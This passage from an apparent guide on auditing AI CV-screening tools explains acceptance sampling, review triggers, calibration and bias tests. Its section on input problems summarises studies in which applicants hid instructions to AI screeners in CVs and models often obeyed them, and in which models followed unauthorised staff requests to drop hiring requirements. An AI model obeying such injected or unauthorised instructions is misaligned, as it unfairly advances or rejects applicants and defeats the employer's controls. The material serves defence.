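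Even a well-constructed rate covers only the applicants who were not advanced, and the share of suitable applicants that the tool missed also depends on how many of the advanced applicants were suitable. ACEDS makes the same point about document searches, where checking only the unreviewed documents can make a search look more successful than it was, because some of the documents it selected may be irrelevant. A well-known order in US litigation over broiler chickens dealt with this by requiring a sample from every group of documents.

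If 800 of the 1,000 advanced applicants in the invented campaign met the criteria, as assumed earlier, an estimated 270 wrongful rejections would mean that the tool missed about 25% of all suitable applicants. The limits of 155 and 465 give a range of 16% to 37%. The employer may be able to obtain the 800 figure without extra desk reviews if interviewers, who see the advanced candidates anyway, record whether each one met the written criteria.

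### From an estimate to a decision

With an estimate of 1.7% to 5.2%, the employer still has to decide whether to send the rejections. Managers under pressure to fill vacancies may well look at the result and decide that 12 errors are acceptable. Acceptance sampling avoids this by setting the acceptable number of errors in advance.

The method comes from factories. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out to protect buyers from defective batches at the lowest inspection cost. The US military later used acceptance sampling to test bullets, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The military tested only a sample because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and skipping the tests would have risked failures in battle.

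In the basic procedure, an inspector draws a random sample of n items and counts the defects. If there are no more than c, the batch passes. If there are more, someone inspects every remaining item, and each defective item found is corrected or replaced. Dodge and Romig stress that the count is for choosing an action, not for estimating the quality of the batch. An employer can use the same sample of files for both purposes.

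Office work can go through the same procedure. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives billing records and administrative work as examples. It says that if the sample contains too many errors, the organisation may inspect every record from that period and redo the faulty ones. The international standard for the method, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also covers records and administrative procedures.

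Suppose the employer accepts the 9,000 rejections if reviewers find seven or fewer errors in a sample of 400. The table shows what happens at different true error rates, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and the employer corrects every error they find.

| True wrongful rejection rate | Wrongful rejections in the batch | Chance that the batch passes | Average number of files reviewed | Average number of wrongful rejections left |
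|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 95% | 830 | 82 |
| 2% | 180 | 45% | 5,100 | 78 |
| 3% | 270 | 9% | 8,300 | 22 |
| 5% | 450 | less than 0.1% | almost 9,000 | fewer than 1 |

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the formulas for these averages. For a batch of N files, a sample of n and a probability P of passing, the average number reviewed is n + (1 − P)(N − n). At a true error rate of 1%, the average is 400 plus 5% of 8,600. The number of errors left is lowest for the worst batches, because these nearly always fail and get a full review. It peaks at about 96, when the true error rate is close to 1.5%.

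The rule carries two risks. The producer's risk is the chance that a good batch fails, which is 5% here if "good" means 1% wrongful. The employer bears this risk, because a failed batch leads to unnecessary reviewing. Applicants bear the consumer's risk, the chance that a bad batch passes, which is 9% if "bad" means 3% wrongful. Factories conventionally allow a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, and the rule of seven in 400 comes close to both. But those conventions were developed for goods, and statistics can't show that a 9% risk is fair to applicants. The employer has to choose the rates and risks itself, and should write down its reasons before anyone opens a file.

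If the employer allows no errors in a sample of 400 files, a batch with a 1% error rate will fail 98% of the time, so the employer might as well review every file from the start. Dodge and Romig compared sampling plans for batches of 1,000 parts in which 0.45% were normally defective. The plans gave the same protection against batches with 3% defective. Sampling 75 parts and allowing no defects led to an average of 340 inspections per batch, because 29% of ordinary batches failed and had to be inspected in full. Sampling 170 parts and allowing two defects led to an average of only 205.

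Sampling in two steps can reduce the work further. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector using a one-step plan checks 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and passes the batch if there are no more than three errors. Under the two-step plan, the inspector first checks 88 items, passing the batch if there is at most one error and failing it if there are four or more. If there are two or three errors, the inspector checks another 88 items and passes the batch if the total is no more than four. Both plans pass a batch with 5% errors a little under 8% of the time, but the two-step plan needs fewer inspections on average. The employer must fix the steps beforehand, because reviewers who keep drawing files until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad batches.

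With 12 errors, the invented campaign fails the check, and the employer has to review the other 8,600 rejected files. Even at a quicker five minutes per file, this takes about 717 hours, or 19 weeks for one person. Reviewers put every wrongly rejected applicant back into the process, so the employer also needs to keep interview places open. If it has already sent the rejections, it should contact the people affected and reconsider their applications.

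Many employers won't have 717 hours. They could instead use the 12 errors to find the cause, have the provider correct it, and run all 9,000 applications again. The new rejections would form a new batch and need a new random sample. In manufacturing, a buyer may send a failed batch back for the producer to inspect, and an employer could write a similar obligation into its contract with the provider. The employer would still have to judge the new results against its own criteria. It cannot reasonably adopt a pass mark without a plan for a batch that fails.

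If the employer treats each vacancy as a separate batch, one failure may mean reading several hundred files instead of 8,600. But each vacancy then needs its own sample, and shrinking the samples in proportion to the batches would weaken the protection. An employer with many small vacancies may find it simpler to review every rejection in the most important ones and sample the rest together.

A more basic objection is that applicants shouldn't be treated like a delivery of lamps. Dodge and Romig intended their tables for cases where inspecting only part of a batch is acceptable, and they noted that sampling might not be suitable for vital characteristics when full inspection is feasible. If a batch of 9,000 rejections passes with a true error rate of 1%, it still contains about 90 people who should have advanced. Unlike a customer who can return a faulty lamp, they may never find out that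 anything went wrong. I think this is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof that each decision was fair, but a weaker one against using the rule to stop a bad batch, because without the rule the employer might send all the rejections whatever the sample showed.

The calculations also assume that reviewers catch every wrongful rejection. If they missed a third, a batch with a true rate of 3% would look like one with 2%, and its chance of passing would rise from 9% to 45%.

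### Fresh samples after a change

A sample of files is evidence only about the process that produced them. Dodge and Romig advise against combining items made under different conditions, and ISO applies its standard separately to each production process. In a recruitment tool, a change to the model version, the prompt given to a language model, the scoring formula, the job criteria or the cut-off creates a new process.

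Combining results from before and after a change can hide a serious deterioration. Suppose reviewers checked 200 rejections under the old version and found two errors, then checked 200 under the new version and found 10. The combined error rate is 3%, but the rate rose from 1% (interval 0.3% to 3.6%) under the old version to 5% (2.7% to 9.0%) under the new one. The employer should draw a fresh sample after each change, as large as the old one if it wants the same precision. The ICO's advice to providers on algorithm changes is consistent with this.

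When the AI system changes, an employer can learn more about the effect by running a set of stored applications through the old and new versions. Reviewers can then read the files whose outcome changed, which are often a small part of the set. This comparison won't expose errors that both versions make, so the employer still needs the random sample.

All this depends on the employer knowing that something has changed. A provider may update its software without notice, and one that relies on another company's language model may not control when that model changes. The contract should require notice before any change that could alter scores, and the tool should store a version number with every output. If the employer can get neither, it can check a small random sample every week and watch for a rise in errors, though with 20 files a week only a large rise would show up quickly.

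For tools in continuous use, the ISO standard makes inspection stricter when quality deteriorates and may make it lighter after a consistently good record. If deterioration continues, sampling can stop altogether, since there is little point in sampling batches that keep failing. The employer should then go back to having people read the applications until the provider has fixed the tool. Checks on the new version should not be lighter just because the old version had a good record.

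## Triggers on individual applications

A risk trigger can catch faults that a random sample may miss, such as the misread foreign qualification that affected 20 applicants. A rule that flags every rejected file with a foreign qualification would send all 20 files to a reviewer.

For each trigger, software computes a signal for every file and flags the files that pass a threshold. The thresholds below are untested starting points. An employer should adjust them once it knows how many of the flagged files were wrong.

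| Trigger | Signal | Starting threshold | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable file | Words extracted per page | Under 100 | The original document beside the extracted text |
| Unusual history | Career gap or foreign qualification | 12 months, or any such qualification | The CV and the criterion concerned |
| Poor audio | Confidence of the speech-recognition software | Lowest 5% of recordings | The recording and the transcript |
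| Hidden instructions | Text in the file that is invisible on the page | Any | The CV with the hidden text displayed |
| Faulty output | Blank, off the scale or inconsistent with the cut-off | Any | The application and the error record |
| Near the cut-off | Distance from the cut-off | Twice the usual variation between runs | The application and the criteria |
| Low confidence | The model's probability or stated confidence | Lowest 5% | The application and the criterion in doubt |
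| Unstable score | Outcomes of five runs | Any change of outcome | The application as the tool read it |
| Two models disagree | A second model's outcome | Different outcome at the same pass rate | The criterion on which the models differ |
| Recruiter's change | An edited grade or outcome | Every change | The application, then both grades and the reason |
| Complaint | The fault that the applicant describes | Every complaint | The application and others with the same feature |
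| Counterfactual flip | Outcome after replacing features linked to a protected group | Any repeatable flip | Both versions and their scores |

Whether to tell reviewers that software flagged a file is a separate decision, because knowing this can affect their verdict.

### Precision, recall and lift

Suppose that 270 (3%) of the 9,000 rejections in the invented campaign are wrongful. A trigger flags 300 files, and reviewers find 45 wrongful rejections among them.

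- Precision is the share of flagged files that are wrong: 45 out of 300, or 15%.
- Recall is the share of all the wrong files that the trigger flags: 45 out of 270, or 17%.
- Lift is precision divided by the overall error rate: 15% divided by 3%, or 5.

Reviewers would have found about nine wrongful rejections in 300 random files, and they found five times as many using the trigger. But the trigger left another 225 wrongful rejections unflagged. The employer can measure precision from the flagged files alone, but to measure recall it must also estimate the number of errors among the unflagged files.

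A trigger that looks sensible can find no more errors than random selection. In *CreateScore*, Roy (2026) had a small language model judge 61 synthetic data-science CVs against five criteria, making 305 decisions. A separate statistical model flagged 68 of these as uncertain, and a much larger language model decided them again. Judged by the larger model, the small one made 57 errors in the 305 decisions. The flagged decisions included only 11 of these errors, while a random choice of 68 would have included 12.7 on average. The trigger's precision was therefore 16%, its recall 19% and its lift about 0.9.

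The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the larger model's verdicts may be wrong. But an employer that adopted this trigger because it flags "uncertain" cases would have had no evidence that it worked. The trigger flagged only 22% of decisions, but those 68 decisions involved 44 of the 61 candidates.

### Problems with the input

A complete parsing failure is easy to catch because the software extracts far too few words, such as 12 from a two-page CV. Partial failures are harder to catch because the word count can be normal. For example, software that reads across two columns instead of down them may attach job titles to the wrong dates.

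Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested how much a CV's presentation affects LLM screening. They invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms with the same facts, including a wordier form, one with paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose and one that imitated text-extraction faults. Six small open models scored every CV separately, and the researchers compared candidates in pairs. Changing the presentation changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the imitated extraction faults had the largest effect, changing 47% of results.

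These rates include changes from a tie to a preference, and commercial tools may well use more capable models. An employer can run the same test on its own tool by submitting a few CVs in several layouts. If a third of the outcomes change, the employer needs a different tool, because its reviewers could not check that many flagged files.

When an application is flagged for a career gap or a foreign qualification, the reviewer knows what to check. If the written criteria don't mention continuous employment, a gap is not a valid reason for a lower score. If they require a degree "or equivalent", the reviewer has to find out whether the foreign qualification is equivalent. Gap triggers can flag a large share of applicants, and they miss those who give only the years of their jobs. A qualification trigger depends on a list of names and spellings that someone has to maintain.

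The reviewer of a recorded interview needs to listen to the answer, because speech-recognition software may produce a fluent but wrong transcript when it handles the speaker's accent badly. Neither the transcript nor a measure of background noise would then show the error.

Some applicants hide instructions to AI screeners in their CVs. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested such instructions in synthetic CVs and found that three of four models often followed them when the system had no protection. Warnings and markers that separated the CV from the system's own instructions reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6% at best. But Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the hidden instructions under a defence that worked well on other models.

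This trigger should run on the 1,000 advanced applicants as well as the 9,000 rejected ones, because a hidden instruction that works causes an applicant to be wrongly advanced. The reviewer should not rely on the tool's explanation. In tests that covered both hidden instructions and improper requests from staff, Roy and colleagues counted 93 decisions that changed in the attacker's favour, and all 93 came with new faults in the stated justification. A simple search for suspicious phrases will miss reworded instructions and may flag an honest applicant whose job is writing prompts.

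Sometimes the reviewer should respond to a flag by asking the applicant a question. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, distinguishes missing information, such as a degree or date, from evidence that the applicant lacks something. It suggests making specific requests, such as asking for proof of a certification. This takes less time than debating an ambiguous CV, provided the employer asks before sending a rejection.

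### Missing and impossible outputs

Reviewers should check every application with a blank score, an impossible score such as 11 out of 10, or an unrecognised label. They should also check every application whose outcome contradicts the cut-off, such as that of the Talenteria candidate who scored 7 and did not advance when the cut-off was 6. These checks take little effort and need no judgement about the threshold.

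A trigger for missing values fails when software fills in the value before anyone checks. The first version of CreateScore limited the length of the larger model's replies, and the model often reached the limit while reasoning, before it gave an answer. The software then substituted the small model's answers and logged nothing. When Roy replayed 12 of these calls, seven ended this way. The software also recorded any label it did not recognise as "miss", meaning that the CV did not meet the criterion. In a real campaign, a formatting error would have counted against the applicant. An employer should ask its provider what the tool records when a call fails, and test this with a deliberately broken file.

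An output can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 but still recommended shortlisting the candidate every time. When they asked four models to check qualifications one by one, the models detected the missing ones between 26% and 87% of the time.

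### Scores near the cut-off

Small scoring errors matter most near the cut-off. Language models are also less reliable at choosing the better-qualified of two candidates when their CVs are more alike, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

In the earlier example, six of the 12 errors in the random sample came from the band of 1,000 files just below the cut-off. If the sample was representative, the band contains about 133 of the 270 wrongful rejections. As a trigger, it would have a precision of 13%, a recall of 49% and a lift of 4.4. This is a good result for a signal that requires no extra computation, but the employer has time for only 400 reviews, so it would have to narrow the band and accept lower recall.

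The width of the band should depend on how much the tool's scores vary. If scores for the same file typically differ by half a point between runs, a one-point band is reasonable. The band also needs resetting when the model changes. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score out of 100 that best matched its own shortlisting recommendations. The cutoffs ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for two others, so a score of 60 could be a comfortable pass with one model and a clear rejection with another.

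This trigger misses errors large enough to move a score well outside the band. If the tool fails to read an applicant's degree, for example, it may score the applicant 2 out of 10, far below the band. An employer that reviews only borderline files will not see such errors and may conclude that its tool makes only small ones.

### Confidence and calibration

Many tools can attach a confidence figure to each output, such as a probability from a trained model or a number that a language model generates when prompted to rate its confidence. With a tool like pymetrics, a score near the 0.5 cut-off is both borderline and uncertain, so a separate confidence trigger would add nothing.

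A tool's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so about 80% of outputs with 80% confidence should be correct. To check this, reviewers judge a random set of outputs, group them by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct outputs. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose that 70 of 100 outputs with 90% confidence are correct, and 60 of 100 with 60% confidence. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points, or 0.10.

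Language models' stated confidence has done badly on this test in other kinds of screening. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.278 in a medical classification task. The stated confidence was generally too low, which led to needless work. The error rate among unreviewed patients fell below 5% once reviewers had checked about 63% of patients, but an estimate based on the model's confidence did not fall below 5% until they had checked 84%. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) also found poor calibration when models sorted research abstracts. Models that found nearly all the relevant papers were often among the worst calibrated.

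A confidence trigger helps reviewers choose files only if the tool's confidence is lower on wrong outputs than on correct ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A tool that is right 97% of the time and attaches 97% confidence to every output is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures give reviewers no help in choosing files. Badly calibrated figures can still be useful if they rank files roughly by how likely the output is to be correct, because the employer can review the 5% with the lowest confidence, whatever the exact figures are.

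Confidence triggers miss the errors that a tool makes with high confidence. If a tool treats a certain foreign degree as a school certificate, it may give all 20 holders low scores with high confidence. An employer that raises the threshold far enough to include them will have to read almost all the other applications too. In CreateScore, 46 of the 57 disagreements were among decisions with confidence high enough for the system to leave them alone. Roy suggests, but did not test, that the signal measured how predictable a criterion was for a type of candidate rather than whether the small model had read the particular CV correctly.

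Choosing uncertain files also adds reading time. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool for academic hiring, found that it sent readers to CVs that a hiring committee would otherwise have skipped, which increased the committee's total work. Reading skipped files is the purpose of quality review, but they still take up part of the 400 reviews.

### Running the same file again

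If a tool rejects an application on one run and advances it on the next, at least one of the outcomes is wrong. The employer can score each application several times and flag any whose outcome changes. An application that would pass on 30% of runs has a 42% chance of being flagged after two runs and an 83% chance after five.

How much an AI's scores for the same CV vary depends on the model. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models score the same CVs four times on a scale of 1 to 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around their average, ranged from 0.04 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.40 for DeepSeek V3.2. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found a wider range in an earlier set of models. Some gave almost identical scores every time, but one model's standard deviation was 29.5%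 of its average score on an underqualified CV.

With the steadier models, this trigger will rarely flag anything except applications at the cut-off, and it never flags a tool that makes the same mistake every time.

A stricter version rewords the application without changing the facts. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on interview answers written by a language model. Each answer had three wordings, and where these counted as equivalent, the system withheld its recommendations unless they were the same for all three. In the first round, 26 of 192 recommendations differed from the reference verdicts. The rule withheld 26 recommendations, 11 of which differed from the reference verdicts, for a lift of about 3. In the second round, eight of 195 recommendations differed, and the rule withheld 11, including only one of those eight.

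One success in 11 is too few to distinguish from luck. The other ten withheld recommendations came from five sets in which two wordings led to "advance" and the third to "defer", so one "defer" held up two good recommendations each time. AI systems also helped to prepare the reference verdicts, which makes even the first result tentative. The rule could still be worth using where a false alarm adds only a few minutes of reading, but the employer should first measure its lift on real applications.

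### Asking a second model

A second model can score every application, and the employer can flag those on which the two models disagree. Without some adjustment, this may flag far too many. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models failed to agree on a final judgement for 39% of CVs. At that rate, the campaign would have 3,510 flagged rejections, though two models would disagree less often than three.

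Part of the disagreement arises because some models score more strictly than others. One of the three models gave higher average scores than the others on everything it rated. Two models can rank applicants identically and still disagree about hundreds of them because one gives higher scores. The employer should therefore set a separate cut-off for each model, so that both advance 1,000 people, before comparing their decisions. Pagan and colleagues found that their nine models ranked candidates very similarly from CVs alone, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order, so the number of flags after this adjustment may be small enough to review.

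Strong agreement between the models also limits what the trigger can catch. All nine models scored cover letters written by two small language models that people can run on a laptop lower than letters from commercial models. An applicant who used one of the small models could get a lower score from both the main tool and the second model, so the employer would see no disagreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how far models' errors coincide, including when they rate CVs against job descriptions. If the second model also rejects 180 of the 270 wrongly rejected applicants, the trigger can find at most 90, however many files the employer reviews.

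A model from a different company, or a simple rule-based check of the required qualifications, may share fewer of the main tool's mistakes. The employer can test this by running either one on wrongful rejections already found in the random sample.

### Recruiters' changes and applicants' complaints

A recruiter who changes a grade has looked at the application and disagreed with the tool. The employer should log the old and new grades, the criterion, the recruiter and the reason. A reviewer can then grade the application before seeing either grade, to check whether the recruiter was right.

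Patterns in recruiters' changes to grades are often more useful than single changes. Suppose recruiters change 120 grades in a month. If 80 of the changes raise the grade for the same criterion, the tool is probably grading that criterion wrongly. If one recruiter made 80 of the 120 changes, the employer should start by talking to that recruiter. It should divide each recruiter's changes by the number of grades they reviewed, because a recruiter who reads more files will change more grades.

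The log has to separate corrections from exceptions. A recruiter may advance someone because the tool missed a qualification (a correction) or because a manager agreed to waive the requirement (an exception). Roy and colleagues point out that the outcome is the same in both cases, but only a correction suggests that the tool made a mistake.

Some systems accept typed instructions from staff, and the employer needs to log these too. Otherwise, a recruiter's intervention will look like the tool's own assessment. When the models that Roy and colleagues tested had no rules about permissions, they followed 65% of requests from unauthorised users to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist a candidate. Explicit permissions and clear marking of the user's text reduced this to about 1%.

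A recruiter who changes a grade isn't necessarily right. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter employee tenure. Recruiters can change only the grades they look at, so the absence of changes among the 9,000 rejections is very weak evidence about the tool.

An employer can use each complaint to find similar cases. If an applicant says that the tool ignored a nursing registration from another country, the employer should reopen that case and then find every other applicant with the same registration, without waiting for a second complaint.

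### Counterfactual re-scoring

Counterfactual re-scoring checks whether an applicant's sex, race or age influenced the outcome, which none of the triggers so far does. The software replaces features linked to a protected group, such as a name or a graduation date that reveals age, and leaves the qualifications unchanged. The tool then scores the altered application, and if the outcome changes, the software flags the file for review.

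In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) reports results for this method, using the original score minus the score after the replacement as the signal. Barach defines a "harmed" person as someone whom the tool rejected but would have advanced after the replacement. When reviewers take the decisions with the largest shifts first, the top 5% include 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% in a random 5%. The rate of harmed people in that top 5% is about 11 times the overall rate.

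Barach did not test the method on job applications. The main result comes from Adult, a set of US census records in which an income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage. Barach also used COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records about reoffending. In both cases, Barach trained the scoring model that the method audited and gave it the protected characteristics as inputs. An employer's CV tool may have no field for sex or race, in which case someone would have to find and alter all the clues to them in the text.

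More seriously, Barach uses the same re-scoring to define harm and to order the queue. A reviewer who opened every rejected file whose outcome changed would, by definition, find 100% of the harmed people. The 55% therefore measures how well the size of the shift predicts a change of outcome, not how many people met the job criteria and lost out through discrimination, since Barach had no independent verdict on any case.

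The gains also shrink quickly further down the queue. The test set had 14,653 decisions, and about 132 were harmful by this definition. The first 1% of the queue contained about half of them, roughly 66 people in 147 files. The next 4% added only about seven people in 586 files, hardly better than random selection. To reach 80% of the harmed people, reviewers would have to read 34% of all decisions. Random selection is also a weak baseline, and the comparison of review queues did not include closeness to the cut-off. When Barach tested how well different signals identified changed outcomes, closeness to the cut-off scored 0.88 and the size of the shift scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

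Outcomes changed for 8.0% of the decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became advances. The other changes must have been from advance to rejection, which is hard to reconcile with a replacement meant to treat everyone as a member of the advantaged group. An employer adopting the method should check how its replacement values affect outcomes before relying on the flags.

The method also misses features that nobody lists. When Barach corrected every flagged decision on the Adult data, women's rate of advancement rose from 8% to 45% of men's. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which the audit had classed as legitimate qualifications. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in qualifications, but re-scoring cannot measure how much.

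An employer using a language model also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Roy and colleagues gave the same CVs different Indian names and found no statistically significant overall difference between caste groups, though individual scores could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and other differences went the opposite way, so these cases don't show a consistent bias. Before attributing a flip to the name, the employer should score both versions several times and compare the results with repeated runs of an unaltered copy.

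Changing only the names can also miss the effect of how people express themselves. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two language models score interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in the UK and 100 in India. With all names removed, the Indian transcripts scored lower than the UK ones, even after the researchers allowed for vocabulary, sentence length and readability. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts had no significant effect on scores, so a trigger based on names would not have detected this gap. Some of the gap may reflect experience, because the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while the UK group included many older people.

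## Bias metrics as triggers

Some faults do not show in any single file, so an employer can detect them only by comparing groups. In the interview study, the language models gave Indian transcripts clearly lower average scores than UK ones, even with every name removed. An employer can use a measure of such differences, known as a bias metric, as a risk trigger. When the metric passes a threshold, reviewers read files from the groups concerned.

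### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied. Suppose 6,000 applicants in the invented campaign belong to Group A and 4,000 to Group B, and the tool advances 660 from Group A (11%) and 340 from Group B (8.5%). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so Group B's is 8.5% divided by 11%, or 0.77. At Group A's rate, 440 members of Group B would have advanced instead of 340.

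The best-known threshold for this ratio is the US four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, adopted it with three other agencies in guidelines on employee selection. The EEOC (1978) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the campaign's ratio is just below that. But the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the rule as a practical way to direct the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a US court to find a disparate impact.

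The four-fifths rule has spread to countries where it never had a legal role. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* notes that the providers audited in the UK usually measured bias with an adverse impact analysis, often the four-fifths rule, and cites this as a sign that some providers do not understand discrimination law.

The US government is abandoning the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, calls the guidelines that contain it unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal outcomes whatever the employer's likely intent. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House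 a rule for review that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and some states have their own rules. Employers can keep 0.8 as an internal threshold, since a trigger for reading files needs no legal status.

The ratio also has a technical weakness, because it depends heavily on how selective the tool is. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, while the second passes at 0.81 despite a gap of 17 percentage points. In the invented campaign, comparing rejection rates (89% and 91.5%) would give a ratio of 0.97 from the same 10,000 decisions.

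### Whether chance could explain the gap

Two groups' selection rates will rarely match exactly, even if an employer picks names by lot. A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. For two selection rates, the usual statistic is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. The part after the division sign is the typical size of a chance gap. In the campaign, a typical chance gap is 0.61 percentage points and the actual gap is 2.5 points, so z is about 4.1. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 20,000 campaigns. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time.

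A single vacancy may have a worse ratio but much weaker evidence. If 7 of 60 applicants from Group A advance and 3 of 40 from Group B, the ratio is 0.64 but z is only 0.7. With numbers this small, Fisher's exact test is safer because it counts every way of dividing the ten places. If the employer drew the ten names at random, Group B would get three places or fewer 37% of the time. One group's selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the other's 74% of the time, because only a split of six places for Group A and four for Group B avoids this. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also gave reasons for caution about the rule.

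The EEOC has a simpler check for small numbers. In one of its examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The agency generally considers enforcement inappropriate when one different choice would reverse the gap, unless the pattern continues over time.

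But a vacancy can pass a significance test and still have a problem. If the true selection rates in the 100-person vacancy were 11% and 8.5%, the test would detect the difference less than 10% of the time. This is why the EEOC relied mainly on the ratio. With a million applicants, even a trivial gap becomes significant.

| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | z | Sensible response |
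|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 of 6,000 | 340 of 4,000 | 0.77 | 4.1 | Start reading files |
| 7 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 0.64 | 0.7 | Combine with similar vacancies |
| 60,600 of 600,000 | 39,600 of 400,000 | 0.98 | 3.3 | Look for a cause if it is cheap to do so |

An employer could reasonably start a full review when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant. It should also look at significant gaps that affect many people, even when the ratio is above 0.8. The EEOC took this view of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record. In its example, the rule disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The ratio of their pass rates is 0.94, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded.

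### False alarms from repeated checks

An employer that tests 20 vacancies at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if its tool treats every group alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce one at least as extreme no more than 0.25% of the time, which requires a z-score beyond about 3.0 in either direction. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%, but more real gaps go undetected.

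The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the average share of alarms that are false. The employer ranks the 20 results by the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as extreme, starting with the lowest. It compares the first probability with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It then finds the last probability that is within its limit, and flags that result and all those ranked above it. If the four lowest probabilities were 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 2%, and the rest were above 5%, this would flag three vacancies, while Bonferroni would flag one. Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice for a trigger, since missing a fault that takes away applicants' chance of a job is worse than spending some time reading after a false alarm.

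Repeated checks over time, such as monthly bias reviews, cause the same problem. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) asks employers only to consider such reviews, and *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, lists them among the good practices that many employers reported to the ICO. Neither specifies a test or a threshold. An employer whose tool treats everyone alike, and who runs one test a month at the 5% level, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the employer tests separately for sex, age, ethnicity and disability each month, the chance is about 91%.

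A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests would prevent most of these alarms, but each month may have too few applications for a real gap to meet the stricter threshold. If the campaign's 10,000 applications arrived evenly over a year, with true selection rates of 11% and 8.5%, the corrected monthly tests would have only about a 43% chance of detecting the gap at least once during the year.

A sequential test works better here. Each month, the employer adds the new applicants to a running total and tests that total. A threshold of 1.96 would still give a false alarm in about 20% of years, because the employer tests 12 times a year. Raising the threshold to about 2.6 for all 12 tests brings this back to 5%. The chance of detecting the campaign's gap within the year is then over 90%, and z would on average reach the threshold in the fifth month.

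Monthly reviews are therefore a good idea if the employer adds each month's data to a running total. It should restart the total when the tool changes, and still check the latest month separately in case something has suddenly broken. Some useful monthly checks need no significance test. The ICO describes an employer whose tool labelled candidates green, amber or red. It found no evidence that the employer tracked how often candidates with a red score were offered a job. A monthly count would have shown whether recruiters ever disagreed with the tool.

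### Combining vacancies

Pooling gives small vacancies enough data to test, but simply adding up the applicants can create a gap that exists in none of them. The campaign's figures could have come from two vacancies that each treated both groups identically:

| Vacancy | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 540 of 3,600 (15%) | 210 of 1,400 (15%) | 1.00 |
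| Second | 120 of 2,400 (5%) | 130 of 2,600 (5%) | 1.00 |
| Both | 660 of 6,000 (11%) | 340 of 4,000 (8.5%) | 0.77 |

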